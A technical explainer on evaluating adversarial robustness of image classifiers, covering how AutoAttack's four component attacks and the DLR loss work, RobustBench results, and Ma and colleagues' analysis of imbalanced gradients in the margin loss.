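MultiTargeted gives each run a different target, but every run still uses PGD to follow gradients. If the step size doesn't suit the network, or if the gradients are useless, the attack can fail on all its targets for the same reason. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that differ in more than their targets. Two use an improved version of PGD, the third looks for the nearest point where the predicted class changes, and the fourth uses no gradients.

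Croce and Hein also wanted a test that did not depend on the evaluator's skill. Defenders usually tested their own defences and chose settings such as the step size by hand. Even some papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines overestimated robustness. AutoAttack therefore uses the same settings for every network and data set. It counts an image as robust only if the image survives all four members:

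| Member | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | The highest loss inside the budget | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | One wrong class scoring above the true class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches one wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | A higher margin loss, found by trial and error | Up to 5,000 evaluations |

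An image that survives everything takes 1,900 gradient computations, plus the 5,000 evaluations in Square Attack, which need no gradients.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size. If they are too large, the search repeatedly overshoots the maximum loss, and if they are too small, it hardly leaves the area where it began. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on four robust networks. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, except with very small step sizes, which did not lead to better results.

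Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, which is enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the search has not found a new highest loss since then.

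At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have increased the loss. The second rule detects cycling, in which the loss rises on most steps but keeps falling back.

Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps explore a smaller area, so it makes sense to explore around the best point. With a budget of $8/255$, the first steps are 16 levels long on the 0–255 colour scale, and after seven halvings they are an eighth of a level. The checkpoints are set as fractions of the whole run, so a longer run explores for more steps before the step size can shrink. Its loss rises more slowly at first than a shorter run's but ends up higher.

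Each update also keeps some of the previous one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here $z^{(k+1)}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach. The last term is momentum, which steadies the search while the steps are still large.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the version of PGD that was most often the strongest. The last column is for DLR, AutoAttack's own loss.

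| | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step $\epsilon/4$ | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the step rule lowered accuracy by one or two points on average, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by four or five. Auto-PGD's main benefit is that users don't have to tune the step size for each network.

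Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks where PGD did best with very large steps of $2\epsilon$. Croce and Hein suspect that gradients are of little use on these networks, so PGD with such large steps works as an "informed random search".

### The difference of logits ratio

The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

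$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest logit, $\pi_2$ the class with the second-highest, and so on. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the classifier is wrong. It lies between $-1$ and 0 when the classifier is right.

Suppose that a network has four classes with logits 12, 8, 4 and 0, and the first class is correct. The margin loss is $8 - 12 = -4$, and the gap between first and third is 8, so DLR is $-0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the network's decisions:

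| | Logits 12, 8, 4, 0 | Logits 1200, 800, 400, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | −4 | −400 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $1 - p_y$, the weight of the true class in the cross-entropy gradient | 0.018 | about $10^{-174}$, stored as 0 |

The other weights vanish too, so the computed cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero.

Croce and Hein ran their rescaling experiment on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. The attack became effective only after rescaling. On the full test set with the original logits, all six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the same 78.94% accuracy, compared with 81.30% on unmodified images, because no step rule can help when the gradient is zero. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

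This experiment is strong evidence against cross-entropy but weaker evidence for dividing the margin by anything, because PGD's sign step already removes the scale of the margin gradient. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the plain margin loss produced a stronger attack than DLR. With the best step size for each loss, PGD reduced accuracy to 40.21% with the margin loss and 44.45% with DLR.

Across all the attacks in this comparison, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. The largest difference was on one of two CIFAR-10 networks by Wang and Zhang, where PGD at its best step size left 56.71% accuracy with the margin loss and 35.15% with DLR. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the margin loss was often slightly stronger. For example, it left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 45.77% accuracy, against 46.30%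 for DLR. DLR is therefore the safer choice for attacking unfamiliar networks. For networks trained against $\ell_2$ changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

The denominator also affects where the search goes. In the example above, lowering the third logit from 4 to 2 raises DLR from $-0.5$ to $-0.4$, although the true class still leads the runner-up by 4. Croce and Hein see this as useful because it favours points where the runner-up is close to the true class and the other classes are well behind.

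AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \frac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

Including the fourth-highest logit in the denominator prevents a degenerate case. If the true class ranks first and the target ranks third, the original denominator equals $z_y - z_t$, so the loss is always $-1$ and its gradient is zero. With the new denominator, the three wrong classes in the example have losses of $-0.4$, $-0.8$ and $-1.2$. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On a ten-class problem, these are all the wrong classes, as in MultiTargeted.

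### FAB and the nearest boundary

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proposed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) a year before AutoAttack. FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, whereas PGD raises a loss as far as it can within a fixed budget. FAB succeeds if the change it finds fits the budget, so a single run gives a result for every budget, while PGD has to be run again for each one.

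In its untargeted form, FAB repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the logits and their gradients at the current point, and treat the network as linear. The boundary between the true class and each wrong class is then a flat surface.
2. Find the nearest of these surfaces. The distance to the boundary with class $i$ is $|z_i - z_y| \,/\, \lVert \nabla z_i - \nabla z_y \rVert_q$, where $q = 1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and $q = 2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget.
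3. Find the point on that surface closest to the current point, and the point on it closest to the original image.
4. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far in order to cross the real boundary.
5. If the classifier is now wrong, save the point if it is the closest to the original image so far. Then go a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continue.

The distance in step 2 is the ratio that MALT later used to choose its targets, so in the earlier one-dimensional example, FAB would go directly to the boundary with class 2.

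Steps 3 and 4 distinguish FAB from DeepFool, an older attack that considers only the current point. DeepFool reaches a boundary quickly but tends to drift further from the original image than necessary. FAB's average corrects for this drift. The weight on the second point is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert + \lVert\delta_{\text{orig}}\rVert},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}$$

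where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the distance from the current point to the surface and $\lVert\delta_{\text{orig}}\rVert$ is the distance from the original image to it. When the current point is almost on the boundary, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the search stays where the linear approximation is accurate. After the last step, FAB interpolates three times between its best result and the original image to make the change smaller still.

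FAB has no step size to tune. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying the logits by a constant does not change the attack's output, because the constant cancels in the distance formula. But FAB relies on gradients, so it can fail when they poorly describe how the network behaves near the current point.

The untargeted version of FAB computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with a thousand classes. AutoAttack's version uses only the boundary between the true class and one target class in each run, so the amount of computation depends on the number of targets rather than the number of classes.

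### Square Attack and random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the network's scores. It changes a random square of the image and keeps the change only if the margin loss goes up.

The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in every colour channel. At each iteration it picks a random position for the square and a random sign for each channel, then sets the pixels in the square to their original values plus or minus $\epsilon$. Every pixel therefore stays at the edge of the budget unless this would make its value invalid. Earlier researchers had noticed that successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually end up there. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because networks with convolutional filters, which process small patches of an image, are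 particularly sensitive to them.

The squares get smaller during the search, much as Auto-PGD's steps do. In AutoAttack the first squares cover about 80% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 29 pixels across to 4.

Square Attack doesn't compute gradients, so masked gradients cannot interfere with it. However, each evaluation of the network gives it very little information. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it typically left accuracy 6 to 10 points higher than the best gradient attack did.

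### Targeted and untargeted runs

Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of DLR and FAB after comparing each with its untargeted version. The untargeted attacks used five restarts, and the targeted ones used nine targets. Outside MNIST, targeted DLR reduced accuracy more than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 networks, with a median difference of about 2.5 points and a difference of more than 11 points on three CIFAR-10 networks. Targeted FAB did better than untargeted FAB on 29 of the 32 networks where both versions were practical.

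Targeted DLR also had 80% more steps, which may account for a small part of its lead. Gowal and colleagues' comparison suggests that the small number of untargeted restarts matters more. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, switching to targets lowered accuracy by 1.75 points here, but by only 0.46 points in Gowal and colleagues' comparison, where ordinary PGD had 180 well-tuned restarts. Targets seem to help most when the attacker can make only a few runs.

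On MNIST the results were mostly reversed, as they had been for MultiTargeted. Targeted DLR did worse than untargeted DLR on six of nine networks, better on two and the same on one. Targeted FAB did worse on eight. Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions anyway, because Square Attack was stronger than both on MNIST.

### Forty-nine published networks

The main evaluation covered 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences. For all but one network, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not ones this large.

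The exception was a network that Qin and colleagues had trained for local linearity. AutoAttack left it with 52.84% accuracy, compared with 52.81% in the original paper. The original paper's attack used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient computations per image, about 19 times as many as AutoAttack uses.

AutoAttack also came within 0.01 points of Gowal and colleagues' multi-targeted results on two standard CIFAR-10 networks, with far less computation. It reduced accuracy to 44.04% on Mądry and colleagues' network and to 53.08% on the TRADES network. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it reduced accuracy to 88.50%, which is about 0.3 points higher than the accuracy under well-tuned PGD.

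Two networks were trained to make proofs of robustness possible, so we can limit how much AutoAttack could have missed on them. The MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. For the CIFAR-10 network, which is on the RobustBench leaderboard, the figures are 32.24% and 32.64%. The true values must lie between these bounds, so AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 and 0.40 percentage points. However, networks built for proofs may well be easier to attack reliably than others.

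### How much each part adds

The large corrections often came mainly from the loss and the targets, not from the mixture of attacks. The clearest example is Adversarial Interpolation, Zhang and Xu's training method for CIFAR-10 networks, for which they had reported 68.7% robust accuracy.

| Attack on the Adversarial Interpolation network | Runs of 100 steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 71.40% |
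| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 5 | 69.36% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 5 | 49.40% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 37.54% |
| All four members of AutoAttack | | 36.45% |

Four more runs with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by 2 points. Changing the loss to DLR lowered it by another 20, and adding targets lowered it by another 12. The other three attacks in the ensemble together contributed only 1.1 points. Five runs of Auto-PGD with the plain margin loss left accuracy at about 64%, so replacing cross-entropy with a margin would have exposed little of the problem. One likely reason is the imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues described.

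Croce and Hein's retrained version of a 2019 MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues is an even simpler case. The published robust accuracy was 64.25%. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 30.50% with cross-entropy and to zero with untargeted DLR. Even ordinary PGD with the plain margin loss reduced it to zero.

On well-behaved networks, the ensemble gains less over single attacks. On the TRADES network, robust accuracy was 55.28% after a single run with cross-entropy, 53.10% after targeted DLR and 53.08% after the full ensemble. Across all 49 networks, the ensemble was within 0.3 points of its best single attack on 40 and more than one point better on only five.

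But the strongest attack varied between networks. Targeted DLR was strongest or tied for strongest on 34 of the 40 networks outside MNIST, while FAB was strongest on five and Square Attack on one. On MNIST, Square Attack was strongest or tied for strongest on all nine networks. An evaluator who ran only targeted DLR would usually have been right but would sometimes have made a large error, and could not have known which results were wrong.

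The most striking example is a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues. Its layers keep only their $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. FAB left the network's accuracy at its original 79.28%. Targeted DLR lowered it to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44% and the whole ensemble to 18.50%. Without Square Attack, the evaluation would have overstated the network's robustness by more than 10 points.

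On Wang and Zhang's second network, AutoAttack benefited from combining attacks of similar strength. FAB alone reduced robust accuracy to 29.10% and targeted DLR reduced it to 29.73%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 26.93%. At least one of the other attacks succeeded on 217 of the 10,000 test images where FAB failed.

On MNIST, Square Attack alone was nearly as strong as all four attacks combined. A network by Jang and colleagues had 93.56% accuracy under targeted DLR, 88.00% under Square Attack and 87.99% under all four, so the other three attacks fooled it on only one image that Square Attack missed. MNIST networks are less linear, which may help explain why a method that doesn't follow gradients did so well, although nobody tested this directly.

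### Where each member fails worst

Croce and Hein judged each attack's reliability by its worst result, the largest gap on any network between the accuracy it left and the accuracy left by the best of the four attacks.

| Member | Network | Accuracy left | Best member's result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 12 points |
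| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Pang and colleagues, 2019 | 88.55% | 0.01% | 89 points |

The main text of their paper reports a 70-point gap for Square Attack, but the larger gap shown here comes from a network in the appendix that combines three smaller ones. Targeted DLR fooled that network on all but one of the 10,000 test images. Square Attack evidently needs more than 5,000 tries on some networks that have no defence against a good gradient attack.

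Cross-entropy fails just as badly, and it was not the strongest member of the ensemble on any of the 49 networks. Croce and Hein kept it despite these results because it is widely used and did best on a different kind of defence.

### Randomized defences

AutoAttack needs several changes to test classifiers that behave randomly:

- Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at the same point before each step. It uses the untargeted losses, with one run each.
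- Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 evaluations. Because this takes longer, it stops after 1,000 iterations.
- FAB drops out. It looks for points just across the boundary, where a little randomness can reverse the result.

Croce and Hein then classified each attacked image five times and used the attack that fooled the network most often, much as Goodfellow had advised.

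The AutoAttack paper tested classifiers from three earlier papers in nine settings. In all nine, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. One classifier's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, and another's from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in every setting, with DLR not far behind. The classifier's output can change between runs, so an input that merely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly the next time. Maximizing cross-entropy works better because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the first wrong answer, which makes that answer more likely to recur.

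FAB's results confirm that it is unsuitable here. On one of the nearly deterministic classifiers it left 66.48% accuracy, compared with 7.19% for cross-entropy.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack's standing in 2026

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It soon became the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose it for *RobustBench* because it combines white-box and black-box attacks, needs no tuning and had lowered almost every published robustness figure. The benchmark runs the four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

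A fixed test works only if the defences are of a kind it can handle. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are generally zero;
- those that behave randomly;
- those that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image.

They think such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They also found no standard test that works reliably for these classifiers, so each would need its own attack.

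The benchmark includes a warning for the remaining defences. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, AutoAttack reports that its result may be unreliable. This automates a check for one of Athalye and colleagues' signs of gradient masking. Xiao and colleagues' network prompted the idea. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

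They also promised to replace AutoAttack if a new attack that needed no tuning consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. That had not happened by 2026, and the RobustBench website still lists AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, call it "the community-standard ensemble attack" and use it for all their measurements of robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard to study how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy.

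AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers is also still in use. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with random starting states, with the attack averaging 20 gradient samples. That is higher than any figure on the main leaderboard, but they caution against a direct comparison because the tests differ. They treated AutoAttack as the main test but not a sufficient one, and also ran Square Attack separately, transferred attacks from another network and varied the number of PGD steps to look for gradient masking.

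The leaderboard is more out of date than the attack. Bunzel counted 98 robust networks in its CIFAR-10 ranking for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the newest from 2024.

RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has reported for each network, next to the AutoAttack result. Other attacks have improved on AutoAttack for 16 of the 98 networks. In 11 of these cases, the designers had added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. For the other 82 networks, the two figures may match only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

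The remaining five differences range from 0.37 to 11.1 points and come from stronger or specially adapted attacks. One of them changes which network ranks first. A network that uses the MeanSparse method has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, so Bunzel names it the most robust. An adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second, behind a network with 73.71%.

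## When one half of the margin loss dominates

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's Adversarial Interpolation network to 36.45%, but Auto-PGD with the plain margin loss reduced it only to about 64%. Vanishing cross-entropy gradients can't explain this gap, because the margin loss avoids them. In 2020, Ma and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they call imbalanced gradients. The margin loss has two terms, $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$. Following the gradient of the first raises the highest wrong-class score, and following the gradient of the second lowers the true class's score. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one, which may be the wrong direction.

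### An example with one wrong class

Their example has a one-dimensional input, a true class 1 and a single wrong class 2. The input starts at $x = 0$ and the attacker may move it by up to 2 either way. Success lies at $-2$, but the $-z_1$ term pulls the attack to $+2$, where the classifier is still right. The following logits behave this way if straight lines connect the values:

| | $x = -2$ | $x = -0.5$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 2$ |
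|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2$ (wrong class) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |
| $z_1$ (true class) | 2 | 3.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Margin loss, $z_2 - z_1$ | 1 | −2.25 | −2 | −1 |

At $x = 0$, moving right lowers $z_2$ by 1 per unit and raises $-z_1$ by 1.5, so the margin loss rises by 0.5 per unit. PGD therefore moves right to $x = 2$, where the margin is still $-1$. An attack that raised only $z_2$ would go left from any starting point and succeed at $x = -2$. On the way, it would cross a stretch where the true class's logit also rises and the margin loss falls.

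MultiTargeted was designed for a different failure, in which PGD climbs towards the wrong one of two classes. Here there is only one wrong class, and targeting it gives the same margin loss. Ma and colleagues found that MultiTargeted left the Adversarial Interpolation network with 66.30% accuracy, so targets alone did not solve the problem.

They also plotted that network's margin loss as they moved an image in the direction that should lower the true class's logit fastest. The loss stayed flat in that direction but rose sharply in the opposite one, so in this case an attack could succeed by *raising* the true class's logit.

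### The gradient imbalance ratio

An image has thousands of colour values, and the two terms may agree on some and conflict on others. Ma and colleagues measure the overall conflict with the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR). For each input dimension (loosely, each pixel), compare the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$:

1. If they have the same sign, ignore the pixel.
2. If they have opposite signs, the term with the larger gradient dominates the pixel.
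3. Add up the absolute values of the combined gradient over the pixels that $z_{\max}$ dominates, and call the sum $r_1$. Do the same for the pixels that $-z_y$ dominates, and call it $r_2$.

The ratio is then

$$\text{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

Suppose an image has three pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $z_{\max}$ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
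| Gradient of $-z_y$ | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| Combined gradient | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| Dominant term | $z_{\max}$ | $-z_y$ | none (they agree) |

Here $r_1 = 2$ and $r_2 = 3$, so the ratio is 1.5. Taking the maximum keeps the ratio at 1 or above but hides which term dominates. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many pixels are in conflict. Replacing the third pixel with a thousand pixels on which the terms agree would still give 1.5.

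Ma and colleagues averaged the ratio over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each network. Several defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. In the first version of their paper, they reported that higher ratios went with larger drops in accuracy when they replaced PGD with a stronger attack. In the later version, they are more cautious and give MART as a counterexample. This defence puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong during training. It has a higher ratio than two other defences, Sense and JARN-AT1, but is more robust than both.

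A fairer test of the ratio is whether it predicts how far PGD overestimates each network's robustness. Ma and colleagues built an attack called Margin Decomposition (MD) to exploit the imbalance. Accuracy under PGD was higher than under MD by 4.3 points on MART, 20.7 on Sense and 2.0 on JARN-AT1. The ratio fails to predict the size of the error here too, since MART has a higher ratio than Sense but about a fifth of the error. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the ratio describes the network before the attack begins, and the imbalance can shrink as the image changes.

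### Attacking with one term at a time

A more direct test is to attack with only one of the loss's two terms. Dropping a term should weaken the attack if the two work together, but strengthen it if the dropped term was pushing the attack in the wrong direction.

Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with four losses: cross-entropy, the full margin, $z_{\max}$ alone and $-z_y$ alone. They compared a network with standard adversarial training to four defences:

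- **Adversarial Interpolation**, which moves each training image towards another example and mixes its label with a uniform distribution over all the classes except the other example's.
- **Feature Scattering**, which creates its training attacks by disturbing the network's internal features and then trains with softened labels.
- **Bilateral**, the method behind the two Wang and Zhang networks, which perturbs the labels as well as the images.
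- **Sense**, which stops each training attack once the loss reaches a set level.

On the standard network, each term alone made a weaker attack than the full margin, as expected. On the other four networks, $z_{\max}$ alone made a stronger attack than the full margin, which is good evidence that the $-z_y$ term was misdirecting the search.

On these four networks, cross-entropy performed almost the same as $-z_y$ alone. When all the wrong classes have about equal probability, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the *average* gradient of the wrong logits minus $\nabla z_y$. The gradients of the nine wrong classes may largely cancel in the average, leaving mostly the true-class term, which could explain the similar performance.

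The same kind of calculation may explain why DLR did so much better than the margin loss on Adversarial Interpolation. While the classifier is still right, the gradient of the untargeted DLR loss is proportional to

$$(z_y - z_{\pi_3})\,\nabla z_{\pi_2} \;-\; (z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3})\,\nabla z_y \;-\; (z_y - z_{\pi_2})\,\nabla z_{\pi_3}$$

With logits of 12 for the true class and 8 and 4 for the top two wrong classes, the three weights are 8 for the runner-up, 4 for the true class and 4 for the next class. If the wrong classes are nearly tied, say at 4.1 and 4, the weights become 8, 0.1 and 7.9. The true class then has almost no weight, and the attack raises the runner-up relative to the next class. DLR would then avoid a dominant $-z_y$ term, although it wasn't designed to. Neither Croce and Hein nor Ma and colleagues tested this.

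Ma and colleagues also tracked the imbalance ratio during attacks on five images. The ratio fell within a few steps under every loss they used, but it kept falling steadily only when the loss was $z_{\max}$ alone. The fall under the full margin loss shows that a high initial ratio need not last, though five images from one network are a small sample.

### Restarts and momentum

In the one-dimensional example, any start to the left of $-0.5$ succeeds. These starts cover three eighths of the allowed range, so a few restarts would be enough. Ma and colleagues found that 100 random starts were not enough on the four defences, even with 400 steps of PGD from each. That takes 40,000 gradient computations per image, about 21 times as many as AutoAttack uses. They also tried momentum.

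| Accuracy left | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 runs of 400 steps | PGD with momentum | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 72.48% | 71.64% | 73.25% | 45.07% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.64% | 67.00% | 70.79% | 42.16% |
| Sense | 59.86% | 58.51% | 62.41% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral | 60.95% | 59.61% | 51.52% | 39.39% |

The 100 restarts lowered accuracy by less than two points on every network. These differences are uncertain because the first column matches the 2020 version's results for the full test set, while the restart and momentum tests used 1,000 randomly chosen images. A sample that small can shift a result by a point or two. In the 2020 version, Bilateral's accuracy was *higher* after 100 restarts, at 64.08%, which could hardly happen if both attacks had used the same images. The main result still holds, because the gap to MD is about 20 points or more on every network.

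Tashiro and colleagues found that random starts barely change the logits, which would explain this failure. If the logits are nearly the same at every start, the same term probably dominates at all of them. Ma and colleagues similarly conclude that the imbalance extends over wide regions of the input.

Momentum seemed to weaken the attack slightly on three networks, which the paper attributes to the attack building up speed in the wrong direction. But momentum lowered accuracy by more than nine points on Bilateral, so that explanation is incomplete.

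Croce and Hein's experiments give better evidence about momentum because they used the full test set and the same number of steps throughout. They attacked Adversarial Interpolation, Feature Scattering, Sense and two Bilateral networks with PGD on cross-entropy. Increasing the step size from $\epsilon/4$ to $2\epsilon$ lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points on all five. Adding momentum to these large steps raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, but it made almost no difference with the smaller steps. Large steps may help because they can move the image past the region where one term dominates, whereas momentum makes each step depend on the previous one.

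### What may cause the imbalance

Three of the four defences use label smoothing. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the true class to 1. Label smoothing sets it lower and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues argue that this flattens the wrong-class logits around each image, so their gradients shrink while the gradient of $z_y$ doesn't.

To test this, they trained networks with and without smoothing. The first version of the paper covered 12 defences and the final one 24, and the experiment appears in both with different results:

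| | PGD, without → with smoothing | MD, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first version | 0.00% → 10.86% | 0.00% → 0% |
| Ordinary training, final version | 0.00% → 7.87% | 0.00% → 0.06% |
| Adversarial training, first version | 46.47% → 51.15% | 45.71% → 44.54% |
| Adversarial training, final version | 47.25% → 48.67% | 46.31% → 46.60% |

In both versions, smoothing clearly made an undefended network with ordinary training look slightly robust to PGD. Under adversarial training, the increase in PGD accuracy shrank from 4.7 points to 1.4 in the final version, and the gap between PGD and MD on the smoothed network from 6.6 points to 2.1. One possible reason is that the final version used a stronger PGD attack, with 100 steps and five restarts instead of 40 steps and two. Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training counteracts smoothing because its training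 attacks push images towards particular wrong classes, which keeps the wrong logits from becoming uniform.

The final version also repeats the single-term test on these networks, and the results don't fit the theory well. On the adversarially trained network with smoothing, $z_{\max}$ alone left 52.19% accuracy, $-z_y$ alone left 48.82% and the full margin left 48.37%. If $-z_y$ were misdirecting the attack, $z_{\max}$ should have been the strongest of the three, as it was on the four defences, but it was the weakest. Ma and colleagues still describe these results as consistent with the earlier ones. Smoothing did bring $z_{\max}$ closer to the full margin, from 12.6 points behind to 3.8.

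On the ordinary network with smoothing, the full margin loss with MD's large, shrinking steps reduced accuracy to 0.13%, and splitting the loss reduced it further to 0.06%. Nearly all of PGD's error there must therefore have come from its cross-entropy loss, its small steps or both, and little from imbalance between the two margin terms.

Other researchers agree that smoothing can mislead PGD, but they recommend different remedies. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that larger steps, restarts and other starting points matter most for breaking smoothed networks. That fits the ordinary network above but not Adversarial Interpolation, where 100 restarts barely helped. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a deliberately misleading defence, Mask-AT, which uses smoothing during adversarial training to look more robust to PGD. It also reports that smoothing can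 bring real improvements in robustness, although too much reduces it. Smoothing alone therefore does not prove that an evaluation is bad, and something else in the four defences' training probably adds to its effect.

Ma and colleagues propose two further causes, with no controlled experiment for either.

Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA) stops changing a training image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Sense stops earlier, for example when the probability of the true class has fallen to 0.7. Ma and colleagues argue that MMA keeps pushing away the nearest decision boundary until all the wrong classes are about equally far away, which has an effect similar to smoothing. They found more imbalance in Sense than in MMA and suspect that a probability threshold is easier for the network to satisfy than a shift in the boundary.

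**Regularising the input gradients.** JARN-AT1 trains a network so that its gradients with respect to the image look like natural images. This may shrink the gradients of the wrong classes more than that of the true class, but the evidence became much weaker between versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, PGD left the network with 42.50% accuracy and MD left it with 15.03%. In the final version, the figures were 19.36% and 17.32%. The two versions probably tested different networks, since the accuracies on unmodified images differ, but on the later network a longer run of ordinary PGD came close to MD.

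The number of affected defences also depends on the definition. In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues counted 6 of 12, all of which lost at least 9 points of accuracy when a multi-targeted form of MD replaced PGD. They attributed smaller drops on other networks to more thorough searching. In the final version, they counted 11 of 24, because MD lowered the accuracy of those 11 by more than one point compared with the best other single untargeted attack. Adversarial Interpolation, the paper's main example, does not meet this criterion because FAB did better on it than MD. The second count therefore measures MD's improvement over other attacks, not how common imbalanced gradients are.

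### Do the usual warning signs miss it?

Ma and colleagues state that the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues cannot reveal imbalanced gradients. They checked the four defences for all five signs. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong. The first column gives this share before any attack, calculated from the network's ordinary accuracy.

| Images wrong | No attack | One step | PGD | PGD, unlimited budget | Transferred attack | SPSA |
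|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 9.75% | 23.06% | 27.52% | 100% | 10.89% | 24.80% |
| Feature Scattering | 10.02% | 22.60% | 31.36% | 100% | 11.11% | 28.20% |
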